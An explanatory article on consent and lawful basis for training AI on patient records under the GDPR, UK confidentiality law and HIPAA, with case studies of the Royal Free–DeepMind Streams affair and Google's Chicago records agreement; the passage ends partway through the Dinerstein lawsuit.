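# Consent and lawful basis for training AI on patient records

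## Patient records, lawful basis and consent: the basic rules

Medical AI systems learn from patient records. A program that looks for tumours on scans, or estimates which ward patients will soon need intensive care, is trained on the scans and histories of thousands of earlier patients, who gave that information to get treatment. Whether a developer may reuse it for training depends on consent and lawful basis. Consent is the patient's agreement. A lawful basis is a ground in data protection law that permits a use of personal data. Consent is one of several such grounds, so training without it can be lawful.

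In the European Union (EU), most of the rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and British judges had already developed a separate duty of confidentiality. The United States has a narrower health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA).

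### From hospital to developer

A hospital record holds codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, laboratory results, scans, letters and typed notes, nearly all of them dated. A training set is an extract from these records. For a program that reads scans, it may contain only the images and the radiologists' reports, while a program that predicts illness needs years of codes and dates for each patient. Besides the name field, patients' names can appear in the text of letters, in the header of a scan file and sometimes in the corner of the image itself, printed there by an older machine.

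Hospital staff or a contractor select the records and remove or replace the identifiers. The hospital then sends the developer a copy, or lets the developer's staff work inside a secure data environment, a computing space from which users cannot take records away. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) calls such a space an enclave and describes two looser arrangements: open download, and controlled access after a committee has reviewed an application. It suggests that the enclave may protect patients best, though the developer usually still takes the finished model out of it.

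### Personal, pseudonymised, anonymous

Data protection law covers only personal data, so a lawyer first asks whether the records are personal. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Processing means doing almost anything with such data, from collecting it to erasing it.

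"Identifiable" is hard to define, and people often confuse three terms related to it. De-identified data have lost their direct identifiers, such as names and addresses, but the law may still apply to them, depending on the country and the remaining risk of identification. In pseudonymised data, a code replaces names and identifying numbers. The code keeps each person's records linked, and whoever holds the key can trace them back to that person. Anonymous data no longer relate to anyone a holder could reasonably identify, so they fall outside data protection law.

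The current official reading of the GDPR on these points comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. In 2026 it issued two drafts for public consultation: *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* in April and *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July. Under the research draft, scientists should use anonymous data wherever it is sufficient and pseudonymised data otherwise. Anonymous data is not sufficient for much medical research. For example, anyone studying how a disease develops over ten years has to know which visits belong to the same patient.

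The same coded dataset can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key and anonymous for a recipient without it. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026), in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, trace this to the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The EDPB's July draft guidelines adopt this "relative" approach and, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), would replace an opinion from 2014. Companies and the French and Italian regulators have disputed when health records count as anonymous.

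An organisation that can identify the people in its data keeps its duties even if someone who obtains the data cannot identify them. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports an English case in which hackers took payment card details from the retailer DSG but could not tell whose cards they were. The Court of Appeal held that what mattered was whether DSG could identify the customers. A hospital whose coded records were stolen would therefore probably not escape those duties by arguing that the thief had no key to the code.

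Medical data are also harder to anonymise than they look. Hallaj and colleagues collected studies in which software recognised that two recordings came from the same person. Accuracy was 75 to 100 per cent for electrocardiograms and 95 to 99 per cent for retinal images, and reached 86 per cent for glucose monitors. The researchers call this "pseudo-reidentification" because the software finds a unique pattern without learning a name. Linking that pattern to a named record would identify the person. They consider re-identification by outsiders unlikely at present. The American Academy of Ophthalmology advises researchers not to treat retinal images as biometric identifiers. Its advice has some support, since image quality varies with the equipment and the retina changes with age and disease.

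### Controllers and processors

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is responsible for them. A processor handles the data only on a controller's instructions. Regulators look at who in fact chose the purpose and the essential means, such as which data to use, so the label in the contract does not settle which role an organisation has. A processor may still choose non-essential means, such as the software.

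An organisation can be a controller without keeping the files. In its research guidelines, the EDPB treats the sponsor of a clinical trial as a controller because it helped to write the protocol, even though it mostly sees coded data. Organisations that draft a protocol together will often be joint controllers. If a drug company draws records from a university's research database for its own project, each is a separate controller, the university for running the database and the company for its research.

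An AI supplier's role can change during a contract. A company that runs an alert system on a hospital's patients under the hospital's instructions is a processor and relies on the hospital's lawful basis. If it uses the same records to improve the product it sells to others, it has set its own purpose, so it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own lawful basis. It has also broken the GDPR if that use went beyond the hospital's instructions.

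### Lawful basis and special-category condition

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful bases, four of which matter for research: consent, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests. The public-interest basis has to rest on an EU or national law, though a private company may use it if that law covers the company's work. To rely on legitimate interests, the controller has to weigh its own interest, or someone else's, against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The EDPB would give scientific research, including research for profit, considerable weight in that balance. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so in a typical project a public hospital relies on the public interest, while the company that receives the data relies on legitimate interests.

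Health data need a second permission. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data, genetic data and several other kinds of data unless an exception, called the special-category condition, applies. Hospitals use patients' data for treatment under an exception for health care, which does not cover building a company's product. A developer needs either the patients' explicit consent or a law that allows research with suitable safeguards, such as section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act or section 10 of Denmark's. Member states may add further conditions for health data, so a project that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

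The European rules may soon change, though less than AI developers might hope. The governments of the member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and nothing is law yet. A new article would state expressly that developers may rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Because this article concerns Article 6, a developer working with hospital records would still have to satisfy Article 9. The governments would also keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

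### A new purpose, and telling the patients

Under the purpose limitation rule, an organisation that collected data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. Treating a patient and training software are different purposes, and training is a secondary use, meaning any use of a patient's record other than for that patient's care. But the GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, even when the hospital passes the data to another controller for that controller's research.

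A new use of patient records can be compatible with the original purpose without being lawful, and the EDPB warns against confusing the two. The hospital still needs a basis under Article 6 and a condition under Article 9 that fit the new use. If its Article 6 basis was public interest, it can often keep that basis. Consent is less likely to cover the new use, because the patient agreed only to the original one.

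A good deal therefore hangs on whether building a commercial AI product is research. The EDPB proposes six signs of it:

- a methodical approach
- adherence to ethical standards
- results that others can check
- researchers who work independently
- an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new

A project with all six features is presumed to be research, and one that lacks some of them has to justify being called research. For-profit projects can qualify. One of the EDPB's examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university and publishes the results. A company that tunes a product on hospital data and publishes nothing would find it harder to qualify. It would probably have a better chance in the UK, where a definition in force since 5 February 2026 covers "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific",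 commercial or not. A project that doesn't qualify as research is subject to the ordinary compatibility test, which takes into account the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the likely consequences for people and the safeguards.

The hospital must also tell patients before it puts their records to the new use, and a company that receives personal data must make sure they learn of its plans. In practice the hospital often sends both notices because it has the patients' addresses. The company need not notify patients individually if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. The EDPB gives the example of a large patient registry with outdated contact details, but it wants controllers to use these exceptions sparingly and to publish the information anyway, on websites or in clinics.

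Notice gives patients the chance to object to the use of their records, though a controller may refuse an objection if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. Breaking these rules can lead to heavy penalties. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) concerns patients' health data and lists the articles on special categories, notice and processors among those applied.

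### Three kinds of consent

A patient who signs a form before an operation consents to treatment, but that consent does not give a software company any right to the patient's scans.

Consent to take part in research is separate from consent to the use of data under the GDPR. It comes from medical ethics and from laws such as the EU's rules on clinical trials. It protects a person's dignity and bodily integrity, and the GDPR does not require it. Consent as a lawful basis under the GDPR concerns only the data. People must give it freely, for a specific purpose, knowing what they agree to, and they can withdraw it at any time. For health data it must be explicit. A single form may ask for both kinds of consent if the two requests are clearly distinct, but consent that satisfies an ethics committee may still not meet the GDPR's standard. A trial can therefore have every participant's consent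 to take part but use the public interest as its lawful basis for processing their data.

Researchers have good reasons to prefer the public-interest basis to consent. If a patient withdraws consent, the controller has to stop using the data and, unless it has another legal ground for keeping them, delete or anonymise them. People who depend on an institution may not feel free to refuse, although the EDPB does not think that being a patient is enough by itself to make consent invalid. Consent is also hard to obtain for old records because many of the patients have moved or died, and those who answer a letter may differ medically from those who do not. The public-interest basis avoids these problems but leaves the decision to legislators and institutions. A controller can still ask for agreement as an extra safeguard, but it then has to respect the answer.

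Researchers who rely on consent seldom know every future study in advance. Broad consent is agreement to a wide range of future research under stated governance. The range must have limits, so "scientific research" alone is too broad, though "cancer research" may be acceptable. Dynamic consent lets participants review and change their choices over time, usually online, and lets researchers ask again when new projects come up. The EDPB describes a network of university hospitals that combines the two. Patients agree to research in a list of medical disciplines, and each project is reviewed by an ethics committee and announced on a website. After five years, the hospitals stop adding new treatment data unless the patient agrees again. They also ask separately before extending the research to a discipline not on the list.

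Under an opt-out scheme, records are included unless the person objects. Silence does not count as consent under the GDPR, so an opt-out scheme always needs another lawful basis.

### The UK duty of confidentiality

In the UK, a hospital must also comply with the duty of confidentiality, which comes from court decisions rather than statute and binds anyone who receives information in confidence, as doctors do. The duty applies alongside data protection law, so a hospital can breach it even when it has a valid lawful basis and special-category condition.

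The duty of confidentiality treats direct care, which is use of a record to treat the patient it describes, differently from secondary use, which is any other use. For direct care, staff may infer the patient's agreement, although GDPR consent for health data cannot be implied. For example, someone who accepts a referral to a heart specialist expects the specialist to read the family doctor's letter. Staff cannot infer that the patient also agreed to the use of their record to train a company's software. To disclose identifiable records for a secondary use, the hospital needs the patient's explicit agreement, a legal requirement or power, or an overriding public interest. In England and Wales the main power is section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which lets the authorities set the duty aside for medical purposes when asking patients is not practicable.

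The duty of confidence largely does not cover information that does not reveal who the patient is. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Source Informatics, a data company that wanted to buy prescription data from pharmacists. The judges found no breach of confidence as long as the pharmacists first removed the patients' identities.

### The American scheme

HIPAA binds health insurers, most care providers and the contractors who handle records for them. They may use records for treatment, payment and their own operations without the patient's permission. There are three main routes for research by others. The patient can sign an authorisation, a review board can waive that requirement if the study meets set criteria, or the hospital can de-identify the data. To de-identify data, the hospital must either remove 18 listed elements or have an expert certify that the risk of re-identification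 is minimal. Hospitals may also share a "limited dataset", which keeps some identifying details, under an agreement that restricts its use.

HIPAA does not regulate de-identified data, because they are no longer protected health information, though Hallaj and colleagues point out that other laws, ethical rules or an institution's own policies may still apply. A technology company that receives such data does not need the kind of lawful basis that European law requires. Coded records that count as de-identified in the United States may well be personal data in the European Union.

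### What an ethics committee decides

A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews research on people or their data. Its members, usually a mix of researchers, clinicians and lay people, judge whether the study is sound enough to justify its risks and whether the researchers must ask participants for consent. A US board can also waive HIPAA's requirement for patients' authorisation, so its decision directly affects whether researchers can lawfully use the data.

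The committee has a smaller role under European data protection law. Its approval is a safeguard and evidence that a project is genuine research, but it does not provide a lawful basis. The committee also cannot decide who the controller is or declare data anonymous, and the hospital may refuse to share data even after approval. Some projects never go before a committee. American research rules do not treat a study as human subjects research if no one in the data is identifiable, and British hospitals do not need ethics approval for work that is properly a service evaluation rather than research.

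### Ten thousand chest X-rays

Suppose a public hospital in an EU country sends 10,000 chest X-rays, with the radiologists' reports, to a company that wants to build and sell a program that detects pneumonia. The company chooses the purpose, so it is a controller.

If the files include names and dates of birth, they are personal data for both the sender and the recipient. Each needs a lawful basis and a special-category condition, and the patients must be told about the plan. Even then, the transfer is hard to defend, because the EDPB would allow researchers to use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary, and a program can learn to recognise pneumonia without names or dates of birth. A British hospital would also need the patients' explicit agreement or an approval under section 251, and an American hospital would need an authorisation or a waiver.

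Now the hospital replaces each name with a code and keeps the key. The hospital's legal position stays the same, and it must not tell patients that their images are anonymous. Whether the images are anonymous for the company depends on what else it has. The company may be able to argue that they are if it has no key, no exact dates and a contract that forbids re-identification. That argument is weaker if the reports mention a rare disease or the company already holds other records from the same hospital. A cautious company would treat the set as personal data and find its own lawful basis under both articles.

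In the last version, the hospital sends no codes and removes the file headers, any text in the images and every detail in the reports that could point to a patient. If no one at the company could reasonably work out who the patients are, the GDPR does not apply to its use of the images, even though the hospital keeps the originals. The company then needs no lawful basis, and patients cannot have their images taken out. The hospital still needs a basis for anonymising the data, and it should tell patients beforehand that they will not be able to get their data back. The images may not stay anonymous, because the studies of heart tracings and retinas suggest that a company which later obtained a named X-ray of the same patient might be able to match the two. The EDPB expects controllers to keep checking that anonymisation still works, especially when someone combines datasets.

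## The Royal Free Hospital and Google DeepMind, 2015 to 2024

In autumn 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS hospital trust in north London, gave identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The app applied a fixed formula and contained no AI, so the case is about testing software rather than training a model. It still matters for training because the regulators had to decide whether work on a new tool counts as part of a patient's care. They decided it does not, so a hospital sharing identifiable records to train a model cannot rely on its patients' implied consent either.

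### The agreement and the records

*Prismall v Google UK* (Williams, 2023), the High Court's judgment on a claim that one of the patients later brought, contains the fullest account of the events. Much of that account relies on statements by Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped build Streams, and those statements were never tested at trial. Hughes had earlier worked on a kidney-alert system at University College London. When that project ended in 2015, the university and the Royal Free asked DeepMind to make a new system.

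On 30 September 2015 the hospital and Google UK signed a two-year information sharing agreement. Its stated purposes were alerts for acute kidney injury and, much more broadly, analytics, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". The hospital remained the controller, and DeepMind had to follow its instructions. DeepMind could anonymise the data for research that had ethics approval, and it had to pseudonymise any data it used for purposes other than direct care.

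A contractor was already sending hospital data to the university for the earlier project. In October 2015 the Royal Free had this data sent to DeepMind instead and added a one-off transfer of up to four years of older records. DeepMind began processing the records for safety testing on 18 November, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. The figure of 1.6 million comes from the regulator's correspondence, and neither side in the lawsuit could give an exact count.

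The feed consisted of electronic messages that the hospital's computers produced for each event in a patient's care, such as an admission, a blood test or a discharge. A message could include the patient's name, address, date of birth and ethnic origin, the test and its result, and sometimes a clinician's typed notes. DeepMind also received coded histories of diagnoses and procedures. Many records were incomplete. Chase Farm, one of the trust's three hospitals, supplied a single year of laboratory data and almost no other history. Some blood samples came from GP clinics that used the hospital's laboratory, so the data may have included people who had never been to the Royal Free.

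The hospital did not ask the patients for consent, tell them about the transfer or offer them an opt-out. Both sides in the lawsuit accepted this.

### How Streams worked

Streams ran on iPhones that only certain Royal Free clinicians could use. It checked test results for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The app used a decision tree published by the NHS to compare each patient's creatinine levels over time. If the change pointed to kidney injury, the app alerted a clinician and displayed the patient's history. Streams needed old records partly because one creatinine reading is hard to interpret without an earlier one.

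According to Hughes, DeepMind designed and wrote the app using synthetic data and first tested it on fictitious patients. At intervals between December 2015 and December 2016, clinicians compared its alerts with their own diagnoses of about 200 to 300 real patients. The Streams database held the other records, formatted and ready for use. The app went live in February 2017 and produced an estimated 52,000 alerts. The hospital stopped using it to detect kidney injury in about November 2019 and had stopped using it entirely by the end of January 2023.

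On 27 October 2015, DeepMind applied to an NHS research ethics committee for permission to study whether machine learning could predict kidney injury better than the national formula, which missed some cases and misjudged the severity of others. The committee approved the study two weeks later. Google told the court that this approval was part of a wider project that never went ahead, and that DeepMind used the Royal Free's data only for Streams. The claimant could not contradict this account.

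### A critique and DeepMind's reply

DeepMind announced its work with the hospital in February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. Hal Hodson, then a reporter for *New Scientist*, revealed the scale of the transfer that April. Julia Powles, then a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hodson published the most detailed criticism a year later in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017).

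Powles and Hodson's main objection was that the hospital had sent far more data than a kidney app needed. According to the hospital, acute kidney injury affects more than one in six inpatients, so most people in the dataset would probably never need an alert. Some had never had the relevant blood test, and others had left the hospital for good or died. They suggested that DeepMind should instead fetch a patient's history once the patient had the test.

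Powles and Hodson also objected that the contract allowed DeepMind to build tools for almost any illness, although the company spoke publicly about kidney injury. DeepMind promised never to link the records to Google accounts, but Powles and Hodson found little in the contract to enforce that promise. They thought DeepMind had so much say over how to store, structure and analyse the data that it was arguably a joint controller. The hospital began its privacy impact assessment only after signing the agreement, and the assessment did not consider the historical records.

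*Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018) printed DeepMind's reply, in which its staff and advisers listed 37 alleged errors. They argued that a hospital cannot know who will fall ill next. A healthy 25-year-old can develop kidney injury after appendicitis, and a quarter of elderly patients with a broken hip develop it. Hospital software therefore stores everyone's history in case a doctor needs it, and they considered it clinically unsafe to wait for a blood test before fetching the record. The contract confined DeepMind to the hospital's instructions, so linking the data to Google accounts would have breached it.

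This is a good defence of an app in daily use. It is much weaker for the fifteen months from November 2015 to February 2017, when DeepMind held the records but doctors did not yet rely on Streams to treat patients.

### Why testing is not direct care

The hospital argued that its legal basis during those months was patients' implied consent, as it is for direct care. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, examined this argument. The Guardian advises the English health service on patient confidentiality and had no statutory powers at the time.

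In July 2016, DeepMind's own outside reviewers told Caldicott that the official definition of direct care left "an unhelpful grey area" for a system that stores many people's data in case they return. They suggested a third category between direct care and other uses, in which the hospital would have to log every access and notify patients. In *Request for information*, Caldicott (2016) instead passed on the existing definition, which refers to the illness of "an identified individual" and includes local audits of the quality of care.

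By October, Caldicott had concluded that implied consent for direct care could not justify the transfer, because clinicians had not yet used Streams to provide that care. She set out this reasoning in a letter to the Information Commissioner, the National Data Guardian's *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016). She added that the published contract did not cover the GP blood tests, for which the GPs were the data controllers, and proposed that the hospital consider taking its data back.

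In December 2016 the National Data Guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, wrote in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) that developing new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the finished product will provide it. Implied consent also depends on what patients would reasonably expect, and she did not believe they would have expected their records to be used this way. After further correspondence with the hospital, she repeated both conclusions in a February 2017 letter, quoted in Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017).

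The Royal Free London replied that NHS hospitals routinely check new systems with real patient data and that no responsible hospital would deploy an untested one. Caldicott agreed that safety testing was important. But a test can be necessary without being part of the care of the patients whose records it uses. In the side-by-side comparison, doctors were already diagnosing the patients as usual, and a safer app would mostly benefit later patients.

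Her view is now official guidance. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, tells developers that direct care does not include testing or developing technology, before or after deployment.

### The Information Commissioner's findings

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, investigated for a year. On 3 July 2017 it ruled that the hospital had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998, the law in force before the GDPR.

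The hospital had no satisfactory legal ground for the testing. The ICO agreed with Caldicott that the testing was not direct care, so the hospital did not have patients' implied consent and had no basis for satisfying its duty of confidentiality. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* says the Act offered no obvious alternative to asking patients.

The hospital had also told patients too little. Its website said that it shared information with outside organisations to provide care, but Caldicott (2016) noted in *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian's Panel* that it did not name DeepMind or describe the project. Patients therefore had no chance to object, and the ICO found that the hospital had breached the principle that protects individuals' rights.

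The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, also concluded in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) that patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their information. The Act required organisations to process data fairly as well as lawfully, and a use that would surprise most patients is hard to call fair.

The ICO also found a breach of the principle that data must not be excessive, because it doubted that the hospital needed 1.6 million records to test an app. Google later argued in court that the ICO had misunderstood the testing, because clinicians looked at the data of only 200 to 300 patients. But if a few hundred patients were enough for the test, it is harder to explain why DeepMind held the records of all the others.

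The last breach concerned the security principle, which also governs a controller's contract with its processor. In DeepMind's response to the ruling, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) stressed that nobody had raised concerns about the security of the data, but conceded that the 2015 agreement could have been much more detailed. DeepMind and the hospital had already replaced that agreement in November 2016 with a longer contract, which they published.

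The ICO asked the hospital to sign an undertaking, a formal commitment to the regulator, that it would:

- establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and any future trials
- set out how it would meet its duty of confidentiality in future trials
- complete a privacy impact assessment, including steps to inform the public
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the ICO

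The hospital could keep using Streams in the meantime, and the ICO did not require it to take the data back.

### Who was responsible

The 1998 Act placed its duties on controllers, and the ICO accepted that the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind only its processor. The hospital was therefore responsible for the breaches. The ICO could have fined the hospital up to £500,000, but only if the breach was of a kind likely to cause substantial damage or distress. A&O Shearman's lawyers doubted that anyone could have shown this.

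DeepMind's status was less clear than the ruling suggests. Caldicott had told the ICO that parts of the 2015 contract read like an agreement between two controllers, and Powles and Hodson had made a similar argument. The clause on other diagnoses and organ systems supports them, because a processor is not supposed to have purposes of its own. But DeepMind seems to have pursued only the kidney alerts, which the hospital had asked for. If so, the ICO's conclusion is defensible for the work DeepMind did, but less so for the wider work the contract would have allowed.

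A&O Shearman called DeepMind's involvement "a red herring". It argued that if the hospital had written and tested the app itself, it would still have used patients' records for something other than their care, without telling them and without a clear legal ground. This is mostly right, because Caldicott's reasoning about direct care does not depend on who develops the technology. But an in-house project would have needed no contract with a data processor, and would not have put a copy of the records on servers rented by a company with its own plans for medical AI. Suleyman and King admitted that they had underestimated people's fears about a well-known technology company working in health.

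### The audit of 2018

The hospital hired the law firm Linklaters to carry out the audit. In its May 2018 report, the firm concluded that neither testing nor operating Streams had breached the hospital's duty of confidentiality. The ICO then asked Caldicott for her opinion.

Caldicott disagreed with Linklaters, which had treated the testing as an aspect of direct care, a view she had rejected from the start. Linklaters had also judged confidentiality by the conscience of the clinicians involved. She worried that this test would damage public confidence, and preferred a principle of "no surprises" for patients about who has seen their information (National Data Guardian, 2018). The two approaches can give opposite answers, because a doctor may share records with a clear conscience, for a good medical purpose, and still surprise the patients. Caldicott conceded that few court decisions address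 the limits of implied consent, so the law remains less settled than the guidance suggests. Similar complaints about notice and purpose arose again in the dispute over Foresight, a model trained on 57 million NHS records.

### Prismall v Google

The ICO's ruling brought the patients no compensation. Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sought it for all of them by suing Google and DeepMind, but not the hospital. He brought a representative action, in which one person claims on behalf of everyone with "the same interest". The others do not have to sign up or even know about the case.

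Prismall first sued for breach of data protection law in September 2021. He dropped that claim after the Supreme Court rejected a similar action in *Lloyd v Google*, and in April 2022 he brought a new one for misuse of private information. In such a claim, an English court first asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy, then weighs that expectation against the defendant's interests. It can award damages for the loss of control over information, even if the claimant suffered no distress. Prismall objected that the companies had obtained the records under a contract with purposes wider than treating patients through the Streams app, stored them before the app was ready, and used them to develop the app and improve their own commercial prospects. He did not object to the use of Streams to treat patients.

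A court cannot examine 1.6 million patients' cases individually in a representative action, so Prismall's lawyers sought only the sum that every member of the group could claim. The action could therefore succeed only if the member with the weakest case had a valid claim. Williams considered a hypothetical patient who had been to the hospital once, for nothing sensitive, whose record did not name the condition and who was not upset by the transfer. In May 2023 she held that such a patient had no realistic prospect of success and dismissed the whole action.

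The Court of Appeal upheld her decision on 11 December 2024. As UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains, the judges accepted that patients can normally expect privacy for any identifiable information in their medical notes. But a claim must also reach a certain level of seriousness, and any patients who had made their hospital visits public, for example on social media, might have no claim. The members of the group therefore did not share the same interest. Prismall offered to redefine the group, but his new wording did not solve this problem.

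Neither court decided whether the transfer was lawful. The Court of Appeal expressly distinguished the claim from one about a breach of regulatory duties, so the ICO's findings stand. The patients lost a practical way to sue together. *End of the road for representative information law claims* (5 Essex Chambers, 2025) says the judgment probably ended representative actions over personal data. Each patient could in principle still sue alone, but for most the likely damages would be too small to justify the cost.

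### Eye scans at Moorfields

DeepMind took a different approach with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where it was developing algorithms to analyse retinal scans. Unlike Streams, this was AI research. Powles and Hodson report that in DeepMind's research deals with other London hospitals, the partners anonymised the data before transfer, obtained research approval before starting work, and announced from the outset what the data were for and how much DeepMind would receive. Powles and Hodson thought that this avoided many of the questions raised about the Royal Free deal.

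The Moorfields project, which trained a model, was easier to defend than the Royal Free project, which tested a simple app. The Royal Free could not simply have copied the Moorfields arrangement for a live app, because a kidney alert, unlike an algorithm in training, is useless unless the doctor knows which patient it concerns. But it could have asked for approval under section 251 for the testing stage. Powles and Hodson thought this might have made much of the project legitimate, though they doubted that storing a whole trust's records fitted any of the purposes the rules allow.

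The Moorfields scans carried no names, but they may not have been legally anonymous, given how well software can match retinal images.

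## Google's agreements with two American health systems

Two American health systems gave Google patient records without asking the patients, and no court or regulator is known to have found that either broke the law. The University of Chicago Medical Center removed most identifiers and sent its records to Google for research. Ascension, a large Catholic hospital chain, gave Google identifiable records because Google was working as its contractor. Ascension's arrangement resembles the Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind, but HIPAA is far more lenient about such arrangements than English law.

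### The Chicago records

In December 2016 the University of Chicago signed a data use agreement with Google covering every adult who had used the hospital's inpatient, outpatient or emergency services between January 2010 and June 2016. One of the patients later sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described the agreement and the data in its ruling, *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020). The records contained demographics, diagnoses, procedures, drugs, laboratory values and vital signs. They also kept treatment dates and staff's free-text notes. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) supplied records for the same research without treatment dates or free-text notes.

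Google could use the records only to identify key medical information and to build and assess predictive models, and it promised not to identify any patient. In return, the university received a perpetual licence to use the trained models and their predictions for its own non-commercial research.

The resulting study, *Scalable and Accurate Deep Learning with Electronic Health Records* (Rajkomar and colleagues, 2018), used data from 216,221 hospital stays by 114,003 patients at the two centres. The researchers trained neural networks to predict which patients would die in hospital, stay unusually long or return unexpectedly within 30 days. For deaths, the models scored 0.93 to 0.94 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

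Models of this kind need the order of events and the time between them, but seldom the calendar date. A hospital can shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days and keep the intervals intact. UCSF took part without supplying real dates, so the real dates from Chicago were probably useful but not essential.

### Safe Harbor, Expert Determination and the limited data set

HIPAA restricts the use of protected health information, which is health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to do so. The restrictions no longer apply to records that a hospital has de-identified in one of two ways.

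Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, though the first three digits of a zip code may stay if enough people live in the area
- all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
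- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and internet protocol addresses
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe Harbor as the more common method. Compliance is simple to check in a table of codes but much harder in free text, where a name or home town can appear in any sentence. Safe Harbor also removes the dates that a predictive model relies on.

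The second method, Expert Determination, can preserve them. Someone with suitable statistical training must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold. The expert has to consider whether the expected recipient could identify patients from the records, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. A file that passes when it goes to a small research group might therefore fail when it goes to a company that holds location histories for millions of people.

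A hospital can also share a limited data set. This leaves out 16 kinds of direct identifier, such as names, street addresses and record numbers, but can keep full dates, towns and zip codes. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients, to protect the data, to report any misuse and to hold its own agents to the same terms. A limited data set is still protected health information, so HIPAA applies to it. The hospital may share it without the patients' permission, but only for research, public health or health care operations.

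The distinction between protected health information and de-identified records matters most when a hospital is paid for them. A hospital may not accept payment for protected health information unless the patient has authorised the sale. If it shares records for research, it may charge no more than the reasonable cost of preparing and sending them. These restrictions do not apply to de-identified records, which a hospital may sell at any price.

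Rajkomar and colleagues described the Chicago records as de-identified apart from the dates, while the agreement with Google called them a "Limited Data Set". Because the dates were real, the records could not meet the Safe Harbor standard. Unless an expert had certified them as de-identified, they remained protected health information, and the university was not free to sell them.

### How a review board waives consent

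Researchers who need identifiable records can ask an institutional review board to waive the patients' permission. Two sets of federal rules may apply. Under one of them, HIPAA, the board must find that the disclosure poses no more than minimal risk to privacy. It looks for plans to protect the identifiers and to destroy them as early as the research allows, and for a written assurance that the recipient will not reuse the records or pass them on, with limited exceptions. The board must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without access to the protected information.

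The other set is the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people and which many universities apply more widely. Its tests for waiving informed consent are similar, but the waiver also must not harm the patients' rights or welfare, and researchers must give patients relevant information afterwards where appropriate. The Common Rule also provides for broad consent, which matters mainly to biobanks.

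Both sets of rules depend heavily on the word "practicably". Researchers can reasonably ask 200 patients for permission but can hardly trace 100,000, so the test is easiest to meet for the largest training sets.

De-identified records usually do not reach that stage, because research on existing records counts as human subjects research only if the researcher can readily identify the patients. Since 2019 the Common Rule has also exempted much research on identifiable health records if HIPAA governs the researcher's use of them. This exemption helps hospital staff more than outside companies, which HIPAA often does not cover.

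The Chicago study did go before review boards. Rajkomar and colleagues reported that each institution's board either waived consent or declared the study exempt.

On admission, the patients had also signed a form agreeing that the hospital could use and share their medical information for research that its review board had approved and found to carry minimal risk. They acknowledged that the research might have commercial value and that they would receive none of it. The form did not name Google, and people signed it when they needed treatment. Their agreement would be hard to defend as freely given, specific consent under the GDPR, but American law did not require it to meet that standard.

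### Dinerstein's case in the district court

Matt Dinerstein stayed in the Chicago hospital twice in June 2015. In 2019 he sued the university and Google on behalf of the patients whose records Google had received. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so he relied on Illinois law and especially on the hospital's paperwork. The admission form stated that any use of his information would comply with federal and state law and with the hospital's privacy notice. In that notice, the hospital promised to get written permission before selling his information.

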